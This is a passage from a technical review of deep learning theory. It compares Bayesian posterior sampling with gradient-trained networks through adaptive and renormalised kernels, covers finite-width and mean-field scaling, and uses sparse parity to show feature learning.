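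Lauditi and colleagues write this as a min-max problem because I(Φ) generally has no closed form. Computing it requires maximising over a second matrix, which tilts the distribution of a neuron's activations until their average similarities equal Φ. The outer minimisation is over Φ. In deeper networks, each layer has its own version of I, which depends on the kernel of the layer below, and only the last layer's kernel directly affects the fit to the targets.

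Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, derived the same balance using large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. They proved that the most probable posterior kernel differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the training labels are not all zero. I is at its minimum at the NNGP kernel, so a small change in Φ barely raises I but can improve the fit in proportion to the size of the change. Some small change therefore always improves the fit by more than it raises I. The theorem assumes a likelihood raised to the power N and outputs divided by √N, which is mean-field scaling with γ₀ = 1.

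Papagiannouli and colleagues' Monte Carlo check gives weaker support than their proof. They sampled a ReLU network of width 128, given six training points from a step function, and recorded its output at a distant test input. The output had mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187 with the sharpened likelihood, compared with 1.879 and 1.977 in standard scaling. Most of the narrowing would occur even with fixed features, since dividing 1.977 by √128 gives 0.175. The means differ by only 0.057, although the test input was chosen to make the two theories disagree. In their numerical solution, the kernel differs from the NNGP kernel at every output value they tried, but for the sampled networks they compared only outputs, not hidden-layer kernels.

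### Tests on images

Lauditi and colleagues tested both adaptive kernels on the 5,000-neuron network from the previous section. Regression with the final NTK matched gradient flow only with weight decay. In their equations, the match fails without decay because the starting weights keep contributing directly to the hidden activations, and the final output still depends on the path of training. Weight decay makes that contribution fade as exp(−λt). In another run with the same 300 images, they sampled the posterior, and the adaptive posterior kernel predicted the average output of the samples well.

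They then varied the number of training images in a task of telling aeroplanes from cars, with γ₀ = 0.3. On larger training sets, both adaptive kernels had lower test loss than regression with the fixed NNGP kernel. The fixed kernel did better on a narrow range of small training sets, because the learned features overfitted. The gain on larger sets contrasts with theories of standard scaling with P comparable to N, in which average predictions hardly differ from the fixed kernel's.

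Each adaptive theory also predicted the hidden-layer kernels of its own simulated networks, including how images of the same class clustered. Lauditi and colleagues plotted the two theories' test losses on the same axes, but they reported no number for the distance between the two adaptive kernels. Their experiments show that each kernel describes its own procedure, but not how similar the two procedures' features are.

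Their tests on other architectures covered one procedure at a time:

| Network | Procedure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer ReLU | posterior | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | kernels align with the labels as γ₀ grows, the last layer first |
| Eight-layer linear, width about 1,000, γ₀ = 4 | posterior | uncorrelated inputs | measured kernels match the theory |
| Two-layer convolutional, width about 1,000 | gradient flow | CIFAR-10 images | test loss matches the theory and beats a fully connected network on larger sets |

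The five-layer result is a limited test of the theory. To save time, the solver was started from the kernels measured in the sampled network, with some noise added, and it returned to them. This shows that the measured kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but a solver started elsewhere might find another one.

### The same network under each procedure

The equations are simple enough to compare the procedures by hand for a linear network with one hidden layer and a single training example, with input 1 and target 1. The network's output is f = (1/(γ₀N)) Σ aᵢwᵢ, and its hidden-layer kernel is the single number Φ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ². All weights start from the prior, with variance 1, so Φ starts at 1.

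For the posterior, Papagiannouli and colleagues give the penalty for an unusual kernel Φ as I(Φ) = ½(Φ − ln Φ − 1). The fit term is ½γ₀²/(Φ + T). As T goes to zero, the sum of the two is smallest where Φ² − Φ − γ₀² = 0, which gives Φ ≈ 1.62 at γ₀ = 1.

Under gradient flow without decay, the averages of w² and a² stay equal, and their common value Φ satisfies Φ² − (average of aw)² = 1 throughout training. Fitting the target requires the average of aw to equal γ₀, so training ends at Φ = √(1 + γ₀²). With decay at rate λ, training ends at Φ = γ₀ − λ if γ₀ > λ.

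| Hidden-layer kernel Φ | γ₀ = 0.3 | γ₀ = 1 | γ₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, and start of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient flow without decay | 1.04 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Gradient flow with very small decay, run to the end | 0.30 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Posterior as T → 0, prior variance 1 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 10.51 |

When feature learning is strong, the Bayesian posterior, gradient flow with weight decay and gradient flow without it agree to within about 5%. When feature learning is weak, gradient flow without decay stays close to the posterior, but gradient flow with decay ends far from both.

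The gap between the posterior and gradient flow with decay comes entirely from the prior. With a fixed decay rate λ, the prior variance is T/λ rather than 1. With this variance, the posterior's kernel goes to γ₀ − λ as T goes to zero, the same value at which gradient flow with decay ends. "The zero-temperature limit" can therefore refer either to a posterior that keeps its prior and spreads over many solutions or to one that concentrates on the solutions with the smallest weights.

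### What weight decay erases

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found in 2020 that when an infinitely wide network in standard scaling is trained indefinitely with weight decay, its features and outputs both shrink to zero. At width N, the data move the features by only about 1/√N, which is too little to offset the decay. In mean-field scaling, the effects of the data and the decay are of the same order, so training can end at a nonzero solution. The adaptive NTK depends on this balance.

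Even very weak decay changes the result if training runs long enough. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) proved that weight decay shifts the end point of gradient flow by an amount that does not vanish as the decay rate goes to zero. Their theorem covers networks with smooth activation functions and well-conditioned gradients. It also covers a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, although that penalty causes no such shift when features are fixed. Once the loss is near zero, either penalty can push the weights along the set of solutions, as in the two-weight example. This movement does not show up in the training loss, but it can change predictions on new inputs. The adaptive NTK is therefore a poor guide to runs that stop soon after fitting the data, even if they include a little decay.

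Weight decay can erase the influence of the starting weights on the kernel while leaving their influence on the individual neurons. In the linear network above, each neuron's two weights converge to the same value, which is proportional to the sum of their starting values. Lauditi and colleagues drew the starting weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The final activations had the predicted average square but were not Gaussian, whereas they would be Gaussian under the posterior with a Gaussian prior.

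The difference is more visible with ReLU neurons. With one training example, a neuron that outputs zero for that example receives no gradient, so weight decay shrinks its weights to zero. In the posterior, only the prior acts on such a neuron, so its weights keep their prior size. Solving Lauditi and colleagues' equations for γ₀ = 1 and T → 0 shows that about 40% of neurons in the posterior output zero for the training example. These neurons can still respond to other inputs.

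### Quadratic networks, where the two end points meet

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied a case in which gradient flow and low-temperature Langevin sampling reach the same solution. Their network squares the input to each hidden neuron and adds up the results. It learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network of the same form. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d², so this limit differs from infinite width at fixed P.

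The output depends on the hidden weights W only through the matrix WWᵀ. Gradient flow with weight decay ends at a value of WWᵀ that we can compute from the teacher's matrix. We add random noise that reflects the limited data, then subtract a constant from every eigenvalue of the result. We keep the largest positive eigenvalues, up to one per hidden neuron, and set the rest to zero. The hidden weights thus line up with the strongest directions in a noisy version of the teacher, which is feature learning.

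Martin and colleagues then added Langevin noise and derived the distribution that the network approaches. As the temperature goes to zero, this distribution gives the same equations as gradient flow. They explain this agreement by showing that the long-run dynamics behave like descent on a simpler, effective loss whose local minima are all global.

This condition matters because gradient flow stays in the first minimum it reaches, while Langevin sampling at very low temperature, given unlimited time, concentrates on the lowest minima wherever it starts. If some minima were worse than others, gradient flow could end with features that have almost no posterior probability.

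The condition is not sufficient by itself. In the two-weight example, every minimum is also global, but the minima have different hidden-layer kernels, and gradient flow without decay can stop at any of them. In the quadratic network, weight decay selects among the solutions. The remaining solutions differ only by rotations that turn the neurons into combinations of one another and leave WWᵀ unchanged. The agreement therefore covers the outputs and the similarities between hidden activations before squaring, but not the individual neurons or the hidden-layer kernel after squaring, because a rotation can change both.

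This zero-temperature limit also keeps the decay rate fixed, so the prior narrows. Martin and colleagues show that at a suitable nonzero temperature, the Langevin distribution matches the Bayes-optimal posterior, which uses the correct prior and noise level for the teacher. Gradient flow and exact Bayesian inference therefore correspond to different temperatures of the same process.

The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and replaces the data with a Gaussian model that has the same covariances. Martin and colleagues also assume that the influence of early training on the later dynamics fades. Simulations of gradient descent with d = 100 agreed closely with the predicted errors, training losses and eigenvalues across many settings. The Langevin result requires further assumptions about how the noisy dynamics reach equilibrium.

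Without weight decay and with limited data, the final error depends strongly on the variance of the starting weights, so the assumption of forgetting fails. In simulations, this dependence disappears once there are too many examples for the network to fit arbitrary noise in the labels. Martin and colleagues conjecture that beyond this threshold, gradient flow without decay has the same error as gradient flow with vanishingly small decay. With noise-free labels, a teacher of width d/2 and a learning network of width at least 3d/4, the threshold is about 0.44d² examples.

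## Deep networks with about as many examples as neurons

Practical networks often have at least as many training examples P as neurons N in a layer, so taking N to infinity at fixed P leaves out a common case. Another line of theory takes P and N to infinity together, with the load α = P/N fixed and the standard 1/√N scaling of the output. The data's influence on the posterior then grows with the width, so the posterior can move away from the NNGP kernel however wide the network is.

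Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky developed a theory of this regime in 2021 for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. They averaged over the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. They proposed a heuristic version for ReLU networks, which worked for about 100 examples and fewer than five layers. In 2023, Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues derived a theory for networks with one hidden layer and a general activation function. Baglioni and colleagues used an approximation to extend it to deep nonlinear networks in May 2026. For ReLU networks, their result matches Li and Sompolinsky's heuristic.

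### How the data fix a single number

Take one hidden layer and give the output weights unit prior variance. If the hidden weights are held fixed, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian under the prior, and their covariance is the hidden-layer kernel K_h. This kernel is an average over N random neurons, so it fluctuates around the NNGP kernel K. For any list v of P numbers, the ratio

q = vᵀK_h v / vᵀK v

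compares the kernel's size in the direction v with its average size. In a linear network, q is the mean of N squared standard Gaussian numbers, whatever v is. Its prior probability is roughly

exp(−(N/2)(q − 1 − ln q))

which peaks near q = 1 and has a width of about √(2/N).

Since q has the same distribution in every direction, the random matrix K_h has the same effect on the outputs as a single random number. Drawing outputs from a random network is equivalent to drawing q and then drawing a function from a Gaussian process with kernel qK. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proves an exact version of this result for linear networks of finite width. With L hidden layers and a single output, the kernel is QK, where Q is the product of L such numbers.

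The training data then select a value of Q. Each layer contributes the penalty above, and the P examples contribute the usual measure of how well a Gaussian process with kernel QK explains the targets. Both terms grow in proportion to N, so the posterior concentrates where their sum is smallest. For one hidden layer at T → 0, this means minimising q − ln q + α(ln q + M/q), which gives

q² − (1 − α)q − αM = 0, with M = yᵀK⁻¹y/P

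The number M compares the targets with the outputs of an infinitely wide random network, for which M averages 1.

| Load α | Q for M = 0.1 | Q for M = 1 | Q for M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.5 |

With few examples per neuron, the prior keeps Q near 1. As the load grows, Q moves towards M, the scale that best fits the targets. Mean-field scaling effectively multiplies the targets by γ₀√N. With one training example of unit size, αM is γ₀², and for large N the equation becomes q² − q − γ₀² = 0. The same equation determined the posterior's kernel in the linear mean-field network.

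In a nonlinear network, q does not follow this distribution exactly. Baglioni and colleagues assume that it comes close enough in the directions that matter for the posterior, at every layer. They call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz, after the distribution of K_h in a linear network. To test it, they sampled random networks with up to 500 inputs at α = 1, using a method that makes rare values of Q common enough to measure. With the S-shaped erf activation function, the measured probabilities were close to the predicted ones. In ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers, extreme values of Q were more common than predicted.

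### Why Q cancels from the average prediction

The factor Q multiplies the similarities between training inputs and also their similarities to a new input. As T → 0, the average prediction is therefore

(Q·k(x))ᵀ(Q·K)⁻¹y = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

which is the infinite-width prediction. The variance contains one more factor of Q than of Q⁻¹, so it becomes Q times its infinite-width value. The expected squared error of a posterior sample is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance. Finite width can therefore change the test error substantially while leaving the average prediction where it was.

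At nonzero temperature, Q affects the average only by replacing T with T/Q in the regression formula. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, point out that rescaling the kernel is the same as changing the prior variance of the output weights, so in this theory a finite fully connected network with one hidden layer can never outperform an infinitely wide one with a tuned prior variance. They call this consequence "somewhat disappointing" for feature learning in such networks.

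### Convolutional networks can reweight parts of an image

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at many positions, so its hidden layer can compare any position in one image with any position in another. At infinite width, only comparisons between matching positions enter the kernel, all with equal weight. Aiudi and colleagues found that at finite width, the data determine a separate weight for each pair of positions.

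| One hidden layer | Infinite-width kernel | Kernel when P is comparable to N |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | K | QK |
| Local filters, different at each position | (1/n) Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ | (1/n) Σᵢ QᵢKᵢᵢ |
| Convolutional, with shared filters | (1/n) Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ | (1/n) Σᵢⱼ QᵢⱼKᵢⱼ |

For convolutional networks, N here means the number of filters, also called channels.

Unequal weights on different positions change the average prediction. Suppose there is one training image, with target 1 and two positions. A test image matches it perfectly at the first position and not at all at the second, and comparisons between different positions give zero. With equal weights, the average prediction as T → 0 is 0.5. If the network has learned weights of 1.5 for the first position and 0.5 for the second, the average prediction is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

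In the first correction to infinite width, the weight Qᵢⱼ grows when similarity between positions i and j correlates with similar targets more strongly than it would for a random function. The network therefore gives more weight to comparisons that help explain the labels.

Aiudi and colleagues looked for this advantage on 500 greyscale images of cars and planes from CIFAR-10. They used Langevin dynamics at or near zero temperature, where it is almost the same as gradient descent, and made the prior variance of the output weights small so that most of the error came from the average prediction. The fully connected network's test loss fell steadily towards its infinite-width value as the network widened. Convolutional networks did best with about 50 filters and got worse as more were added.

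In deeper convolutional networks, the weights apply to pairs of paths through the layers rather than pairs of positions. For example, if a 2 × 2 filter moves across a 3 × 3 grid, sixteen paths lead back to only nine positions. Baglioni and colleagues sampled such networks on the task of distinguishing pullovers from coats in FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With 500 training images and 125 channels per layer, the average predictions for individual test images differed appreciably from their infinite-width values, and the theory reproduced much of this difference. In a ten-class version of the experiment, the theory predicted the overall accuracy trends correctly but overestimated many of the individual shifts.

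Despite these shifts, networks with fewer channels had higher test error when separating pullovers from coats, and their predictions were more variable. A convolutional posterior can therefore learn which parts of an image matter even when reducing the network's width does not improve accuracy.

### How well the theory predicts sampled networks

The main experiments of Baglioni and colleagues used fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. The tasks were to separate handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST), to separate cars from planes (CIFAR-10), and to learn a linear function of random Gaussian inputs. The largest training sets had 500 examples, a load of 2.5 examples per neuron in a layer. Most runs were at temperature T = 0.1.

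They sampled each posterior with Langevin steps and, separately, with a version of HMC that sets its trajectory length automatically. Each Langevin result used about ten million network states. In five-layer networks, two chains with different starting weights agreed on the average and spread of predictions for individual test images.

The infinite-width theory became less accurate as depth and load grew, and sometimes predicted the wrong trend with depth. Baglioni and colleagues scored the rescaled theory's improvement by dividing its squared relative errors by those of the infinite-width theory and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over the infinite-width theory.

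| Activation function | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Erf | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the theory explains about 95 to 99% of the finite-width effect. Scores on individual datasets range from 90.5 to 99.9%. They are high partly because the infinite-width theory is a weak baseline at large depth, and both losses depend only on the network's outputs.

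The theory also worked for classification with ten outputs, where it reproduced the trends in training and test accuracy as depth increased. On FashionMNIST, with 500 examples and 250 neurons per layer, going from one hidden layer to five raised training accuracy from 93% to over 99% and lowered test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%.

The predictions began to fail for random Gaussian inputs at a load of 2.5. In ReLU networks with more than three hidden layers, they drifted from the sampled losses as depth increased. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predictions stayed accurate at the same load and at moderate depth. Baglioni and colleagues expect small errors to accumulate from layer to layer, so deeper networks could show the same drift on images.

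### Chains that looked settled for millions of steps

A more abrupt failure appeared in ReLU networks on the cars-and-planes task at T = 0.01 and a load of 2.5. With up to five hidden layers, sampled losses followed the smooth curve that the theory predicts. With six or more, a chain settled on that curve for a long time, then its training and test losses both dropped suddenly and settled at lower values.

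The first state is metastable, meaning it looks like equilibrium until the chain leaves it. It lasted up to millions of steps with Langevin sampling and two other methods, but only a few hundred with HMC, whose steps move the weights much further. All four methods gave matching losses before and after the drop. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a chain return to the higher losses. The drop became more pronounced when they increased P and N together, so small network size is unlikely to explain it.

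The usual checks could not distinguish the two states, because the estimated statistical error levelled off within each, as it should in a settled chain. If Baglioni and colleagues had stopped the runs earlier, they would have found good agreement between the theory and what appeared to be the posterior. The later state may itself be metastable, so they call it the "putative" equilibrium.

The researchers know of no mechanism that explains the transition. In the example with seven hidden layers, predictions for individual test images remained similar after the drop in loss, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the network computes something entirely different. Losses and predictions also cannot show whether the hidden layers reorganise. Comparing trained networks with posterior samples in this regime could give different results depending on how long the chains run.

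### Class structure that a rescaled kernel misses

The renormalised kernel QK has exactly the same pattern of similarities as the NNGP kernel, but the hidden-layer kernel does not. For one fully connected hidden layer at T → 0, Aiudi and colleagues calculated the posterior average of the hidden-layer kernel. With unit prior variance on the output weights, it is

K − (1/N)(K − yyᵀ/Q)

The term yyᵀ raises the similarity between examples whose targets have the same sign and lowers it between those with opposite signs. Each entry changes by only about 1/N, as in very wide networks, but the changes all follow the pattern of the targets. In the direction of y, the matrix yyᵀ/N has size ‖y‖²/N, which is about α for targets near ±1. Together, these small changes can therefore have a large effect on the fit.

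Mean-field scaling can make the same pattern visible in individual kernel entries. Baglioni and colleagues sampled ReLU networks with four hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images of cars and planes, with γ₀ = 1. At a width of 4,000, with the images sorted by class, the sampled last-layer kernel had strong class blocks, but the renormalised kernel, which was the NNGP kernel multiplied by 0.119, had none.

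The renormalised kernel missed this structure but still predicted the test error well. Mean-field networks had much lower test error than networks in standard scaling, almost entirely because their predictions had lower variance. The error of the average prediction was similar in the two scalings.

A short calculation for a linear network shows how strong class blocks can leave the average prediction unchanged. Let f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y be the average prediction with the original kernel, which equals the target on every training input. Learning adds a component c·f̂(x)f̂(x′) to the hidden-layer kernel, and on the training set this component is c·yyᵀ. As T → 0, regression with the new kernel gives

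[k(x) + c·f̂(x)y]ᵀ(K + c·yyᵀ)⁻¹y = f̂(x)(1 + cs)/(1 + cs) = f̂(x)

where s = yᵀK⁻¹y. The prediction is the same for every positive c, so it contains no information about how strong the blocks are. An accurate prediction of the test error therefore does not show that a theory has described the features. Nor does the absence of blocks from the renormalised kernel show that the posterior lacks them.

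This argument is exact for linear networks, but the experiment used ReLU. Sampling was also difficult in the mean-field runs. At a width of 2,500, the temperature had to be as low as 0.00004, and after eight million steps two chains still had an R̂ of about 1.4, far from convergence. For most images, the average prediction roughly matched the theory, but for a small group it differed more clearly. Baglioni and colleagues saw the same pattern in mean-field runs that were closer to convergence. This may be because nonlinear features also shift the average prediction in ways that rescaling cannot capture.

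### The disagreement about rich networks

Lauditi and colleagues object that the average prediction of the fixed kernel does not describe networks in the rich regime. Their adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the NNGP kernel on larger training sets. A single factor Q cannot produce this improvement at zero temperature because it cancels out of the average prediction.

Baglioni and colleagues reply that the number of examples per neuron, P/N, may matter more than the choice between standard and mean-field scaling. They argue that when P is comparable to N, a fully connected network can extract only a limited amount of structure from the data, and a few numbers are enough to describe how that structure affects the outputs. More complex adaptation may need perhaps on the order of N² examples. They accept that some tasks may produce larger differences in the average prediction and leave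 those to later work.

The unscaled NNGP kernel also seems a poor baseline, because rescaling it already closes most of the gap between infinite-width theory and sampled networks. An adaptive theory should have to beat the rescaled kernel, which is also much easier to compute because adaptive theories require solving coupled equations for a P × P matrix at each layer. Published tests of adaptive theories have covered two to four hidden layers, compared with ten for the rescaled kernel.

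The argument about baselines is strongest at nonzero temperature, where Q changes the effective regularisation from T to T/Q. A reader comparing results with the unscaled kernel could mistake this change for a benefit of learned features. The argument about scaling is less convincing as an answer to Lauditi and colleagues. Their theory still predicts an adapted kernel when N goes to infinity at fixed P, where there are even fewer examples per neuron.

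Experiments on nonlinear networks are therefore needed to determine how much the average prediction changes. In a small mean-field test, Papagiannouli and colleagues found only a slight change. A decisive experiment would compare the average predictions of well-converged mean-field samples with those of the best rescaled kernel, image by image, and measure the hidden-layer kernels in the same networks.

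### Do cold posteriors generalise like trained networks?

One reason to study the posterior is that, at low temperature, it typically generalises about as well as a trained network. Baglioni and colleagues take this claim from earlier work and do not test it in their 2026 experiments. One study they cite, by Avidan and colleagues, supports the claim only partly, because either the posterior or the gradient-driven phase could be clearly more accurate, depending on the chosen variances.

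In *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) compared ReLU networks trained with Adam to the infinite-width Bayesian prediction, not to sampled networks of the same width. The trained networks had one hidden layer, with tuned learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and the Bayesian prediction used the best temperature and prior variances. The datasets were greyscale CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet photographs that they first passed through a pretrained network.

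The two generalised about equally well, with Adam slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at a load of about 15. They inferred from this that Adam's solutions are not qualitatively different from those in the posterior. But the infinite-width posterior has fixed features, so similar test error shows only that any features Adam learned brought little benefit on these tasks, not that a finite posterior would contain the same features.

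The match also broke down on a synthetic task with 12 input features and 1,600 training examples. Training errors were comparable, but the infinite-width model overfitted and had a higher test error than the networks trained with Adam. The theory assumes that the input dimension grows with P, so it does not cover this task. Practical datasets can also have many more examples than input dimensions.

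The same paper does find learned structure in posterior samples of finite-width networks. With several outputs, Q becomes a matrix, and its entries predict the overlaps between the weights leading to different outputs. In networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the output weights for cars, ships and trucks had clearly negative overlaps, as predicted. At infinite width, these overlaps are zero. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that the three kinds of vehicle share hidden features, so their output weights have to oppose one another for the network to distinguish them. The comparison with Adam covered only errors and accuracies, so it doesn't show whether Adam produces the same overlaps.

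Aiudi and colleagues used Adam to train networks with one hidden layer on random inputs, with labels from a linear rule, and measured the hidden-layer kernel before and after training. They increased P and N together, keeping α = 1. In fully connected networks, the average kernel change for pairs of examples labelled 1 shrank as 1/N, as the posterior theory predicts. In convolutional networks, the changes did not vanish as the networks grew, which also matches the theory.

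Adam therefore reproduced the predicted difference between the two architectures without sampling the posterior. But the test measured how the changes scale with network size, and two kernels can scale the same way and still have different entries. Aiudi and colleagues caution that practical optimisers may produce forms of feature learning that the posterior lacks.

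## Sparse parity and the onset of feature learning in the posterior

On the image tasks discussed so far, fixed features work fairly well, so a low test error is weak evidence that a network has learned new ones. On sparse parity, fixed features fail at training-set sizes where a network that finds the relevant inputs succeeds. Good predictions at those sizes are therefore direct evidence of feature learning.

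### A task that defeats fixed features

In sparse parity, each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1 at random. The target is the product of k of them, and the learner has to work out which k. Suppose d = 6 and the relevant entries are the first, second and fourth. For (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1), the target is (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. Flipping any one of the relevant entries flips the target, which doesn't depend on the others. Knowing only two of the relevant entries doesn't help predict the target, because their product agrees with it exactly half the time.

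Göring and colleagues used d = 35 and k = 4, which gives 52,360 possible sets of relevant inputs. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set survives is below 0.2%, so a learner that could check every set would need very little data.

Kernel regression needs far more examples. Its prediction is a weighted sum of P functions, one per training example, which the kernel determines without using the labels. The 52,360 possible targets are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so these P functions can capture at most P units of the total variance. That is an average of P/52,360 per target, or 2% with 1,000 examples and 19% with 10,000. The NNGP kernel of a fully connected network treats all inputs alike, so it has no advantage on any particular set of them. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues,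 2023) gives the general rule that any fixed kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples for a low squared error, although about k log d examples contain enough information to identify the target.

Once a network has identified the four relevant inputs, eight ReLU neurons are enough to reproduce the target exactly. Each neuron has a weight of +1 or −1 on each relevant input, zero on the rest, and an output weight of ±½, with suitable signs.

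### The forces on each neuron

Göring and colleagues ran Langevin sampling on networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons in standard scaling. They average the loss over examples instead of summing it, and set the noise with a parameter κ, which corresponds to a temperature of T = κ²P. Expanding the squared error splits the data's contribution to −log p into three parts:

(1/2κ²N) Σᵢ aᵢ²S(wᵢ) + (1/2κ²N) Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢaⱼG(wᵢ, wⱼ) − (1/κ²√N) Σᵢ aᵢJ(wᵢ)

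Here wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. S, G and J are all averages over the training examples:

- S, the self-energy, is the neuron's squared activation. It penalises neurons with large activations.
- J, the alignment with the data, is the activation times the target. It rewards neurons whose activity goes up and down with the target.
- G, the interaction, is the product of two neurons' activations. Once one neuron supplies part of the output, a second neuron that supplies the same part gains less.

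A neuron with weight w on each of the four relevant inputs and zero elsewhere has activation 4w when all four inputs are +1. This happens in one case out of 16, and the target is then +1. In four cases out of 16, exactly one of the four inputs is −1, the activation is 2w and the target is −1. In the other cases the activation is zero. With unlimited data, J is therefore −w/4 and S is 2w², so the neuron's correlation with the target, J/√S, is only −0.18. Even a neuron with weight on exactly the right inputs is a poor predictor by itself, so several have to grow together.

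### The critical number of examples

At κ = 0.005, the overlap m between output and target stayed near zero with 100 training examples but was clearly nonzero by 1,000, so the critical number of examples lies between the two. Above it, 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31.

Adding examples does not increase the data's overall weight relative to the prior here, because T rises in proportion to P, but a rough calculation suggests why more examples still matter. Define a solution's penalty as the amount it adds to −log p. The lowest penalty for an eight-neuron parity solution is about 1,070, regardless of the number of examples. Memorising the labels through small changes to all the neurons instead has a penalty of ½yᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y in the wide-network approximation. This is roughly 400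 for 100 examples but several thousand for 1,000, because the NNGP kernel gives very little variance to patterns that involve more than two inputs. The parity solution therefore comes to have the lower penalty somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples. This estimate ignores how many similar weight settings surround each solution, so it supports only the order of magnitude.

### Three theories of the same samples

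Göring and colleagues compared the sampled networks with three theories. The simplest is the fixed NNGP kernel. The next is a mean-field theory, which here means an approximation for the interactions and has nothing to do with mean-field scaling. It treats each neuron as an independent draw from one shared distribution and replaces the other neurons by their average output. With unit prior variance on the output weights, the overlap must then satisfy

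m = (1 − m)·⟨J²/(κ² + S/N)⟩

where the brackets average over the neuron's input weights. Their distribution depends on m and on the data, which creates feedback. With a fixed kernel, the distribution stays at the prior, so m can only rise smoothly.

The plain mean-field theory predicts an abrupt onset but far too little improvement afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the shortfall to input feature selection. In a sampled network, a neuron that happens to align slightly better with the target receives a larger gradient, so its weights on the relevant inputs grow and its alignment improves further. Its contribution also reduces the remaining error, which weakens the signal to every other neuron, and weight decay then shrinks their weights.

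Their third theory adds this effect by giving each input its own prior variance, shared by all neurons and set to roughly the average squared weight on that input. If the weights on a relevant input grow a little, the penalty on them falls and they grow more. The same feedback shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs. Statisticians call this method automatic relevance determination.

| | Fixed kernel | Plain mean-field | Learnable input variances | Sampled networks |
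|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap m as P grows | smooth rise | abrupt onset | abrupt onset | abrupt onset between P = 100 and 1,000 |
| Test error after onset | at least 98% of the target's variance at P = 1,000, 81% at 10,000 | falls much too slowly | closely matches the samples | falls rapidly |
| Weights on relevant inputs | same as prior | slightly enlarged | strongly enlarged | strongly enlarged |
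| Neurons aligned with target | none | all weakly | a few strongly | 9 of 512 |
| Critical κ² with unlimited data | no transition | proportional to 1/√(dk) | proportional to 1/√k | not derived |

The percentages for the fixed kernel follow from the variance argument above. The last row shows the effect of input selection most clearly. For d = 35 and k = 4, the plain theory's formula puts the critical κ at about 0.03. Learnable variances remove a factor of √35 from the scaling, which makes the critical κ² roughly six times as large. However, the proof assumes that the relevant inputs already have a small advantage that does not shrink as d grows. It explains how a network amplifies this advantage, but not how the advantage first arises.

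The theory with learnable variances also matched the samples across seven noise levels, and reproduced a range near κ = 0.05 where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues added the variances because the samples showed strong input selection, but the sampled network has a fixed prior. The match is good evidence that input selection explains the learning curves, though the extra equations do not follow from the network's own posterior.

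### Equilibrium or a good starting direction?

These experiments show that a Bayesian posterior in standard scaling can learn features at finite width. The sampled networks solved a task that no fixed kernel could solve with so little data, and their weights show how they did it.

These results are weaker evidence that the posterior contains these features independently of any training process. At κ = 0.005 the Langevin noise is small, and all runs started from random weights and took up to 7.5 million steps. A chain could find the relevant inputs by following the gradient, as an ordinary optimiser would, and then stay there even if that solution doesn't carry most of the posterior probability. Göring and colleagues also solved their mean-field equations by Langevin steps from random weights, so the theory and the experiment share this bias. Starting some chains at the eight-neuron solution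 would test this. If they left it at P = 100 but stayed at P = 1,000, the observed threshold would be a property of the posterior. For some teacher networks, reaching the posterior is provably hard for samplers.

The small number of specialised neurons may also be either a property of the posterior or a remnant of competition between neurons during the run. Replacing one ReLU neuron with two copies, with all input and output weights divided by √2, changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights, so the prior density is the same for 8 specialised neurons as for 80. If the posterior favours a few, it must be because more nearby weight settings work equally well.

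### How SGD finds the relevant inputs

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of k relevant inputs out of d, with k from two to four and d up to 30, drawing fresh examples at every step. They tested fifteen kinds of network, from ReLU networks of various widths to a single neuron with a sine activation. Each kind learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best possible for algorithms that rely on noisy averages over the data.

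The error often stays flat for most of training and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that the drop is not the result of SGD searching at random until it gets lucky. None of a million runs finished much faster than the median, whereas random search would often succeed early. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples SGD drew.

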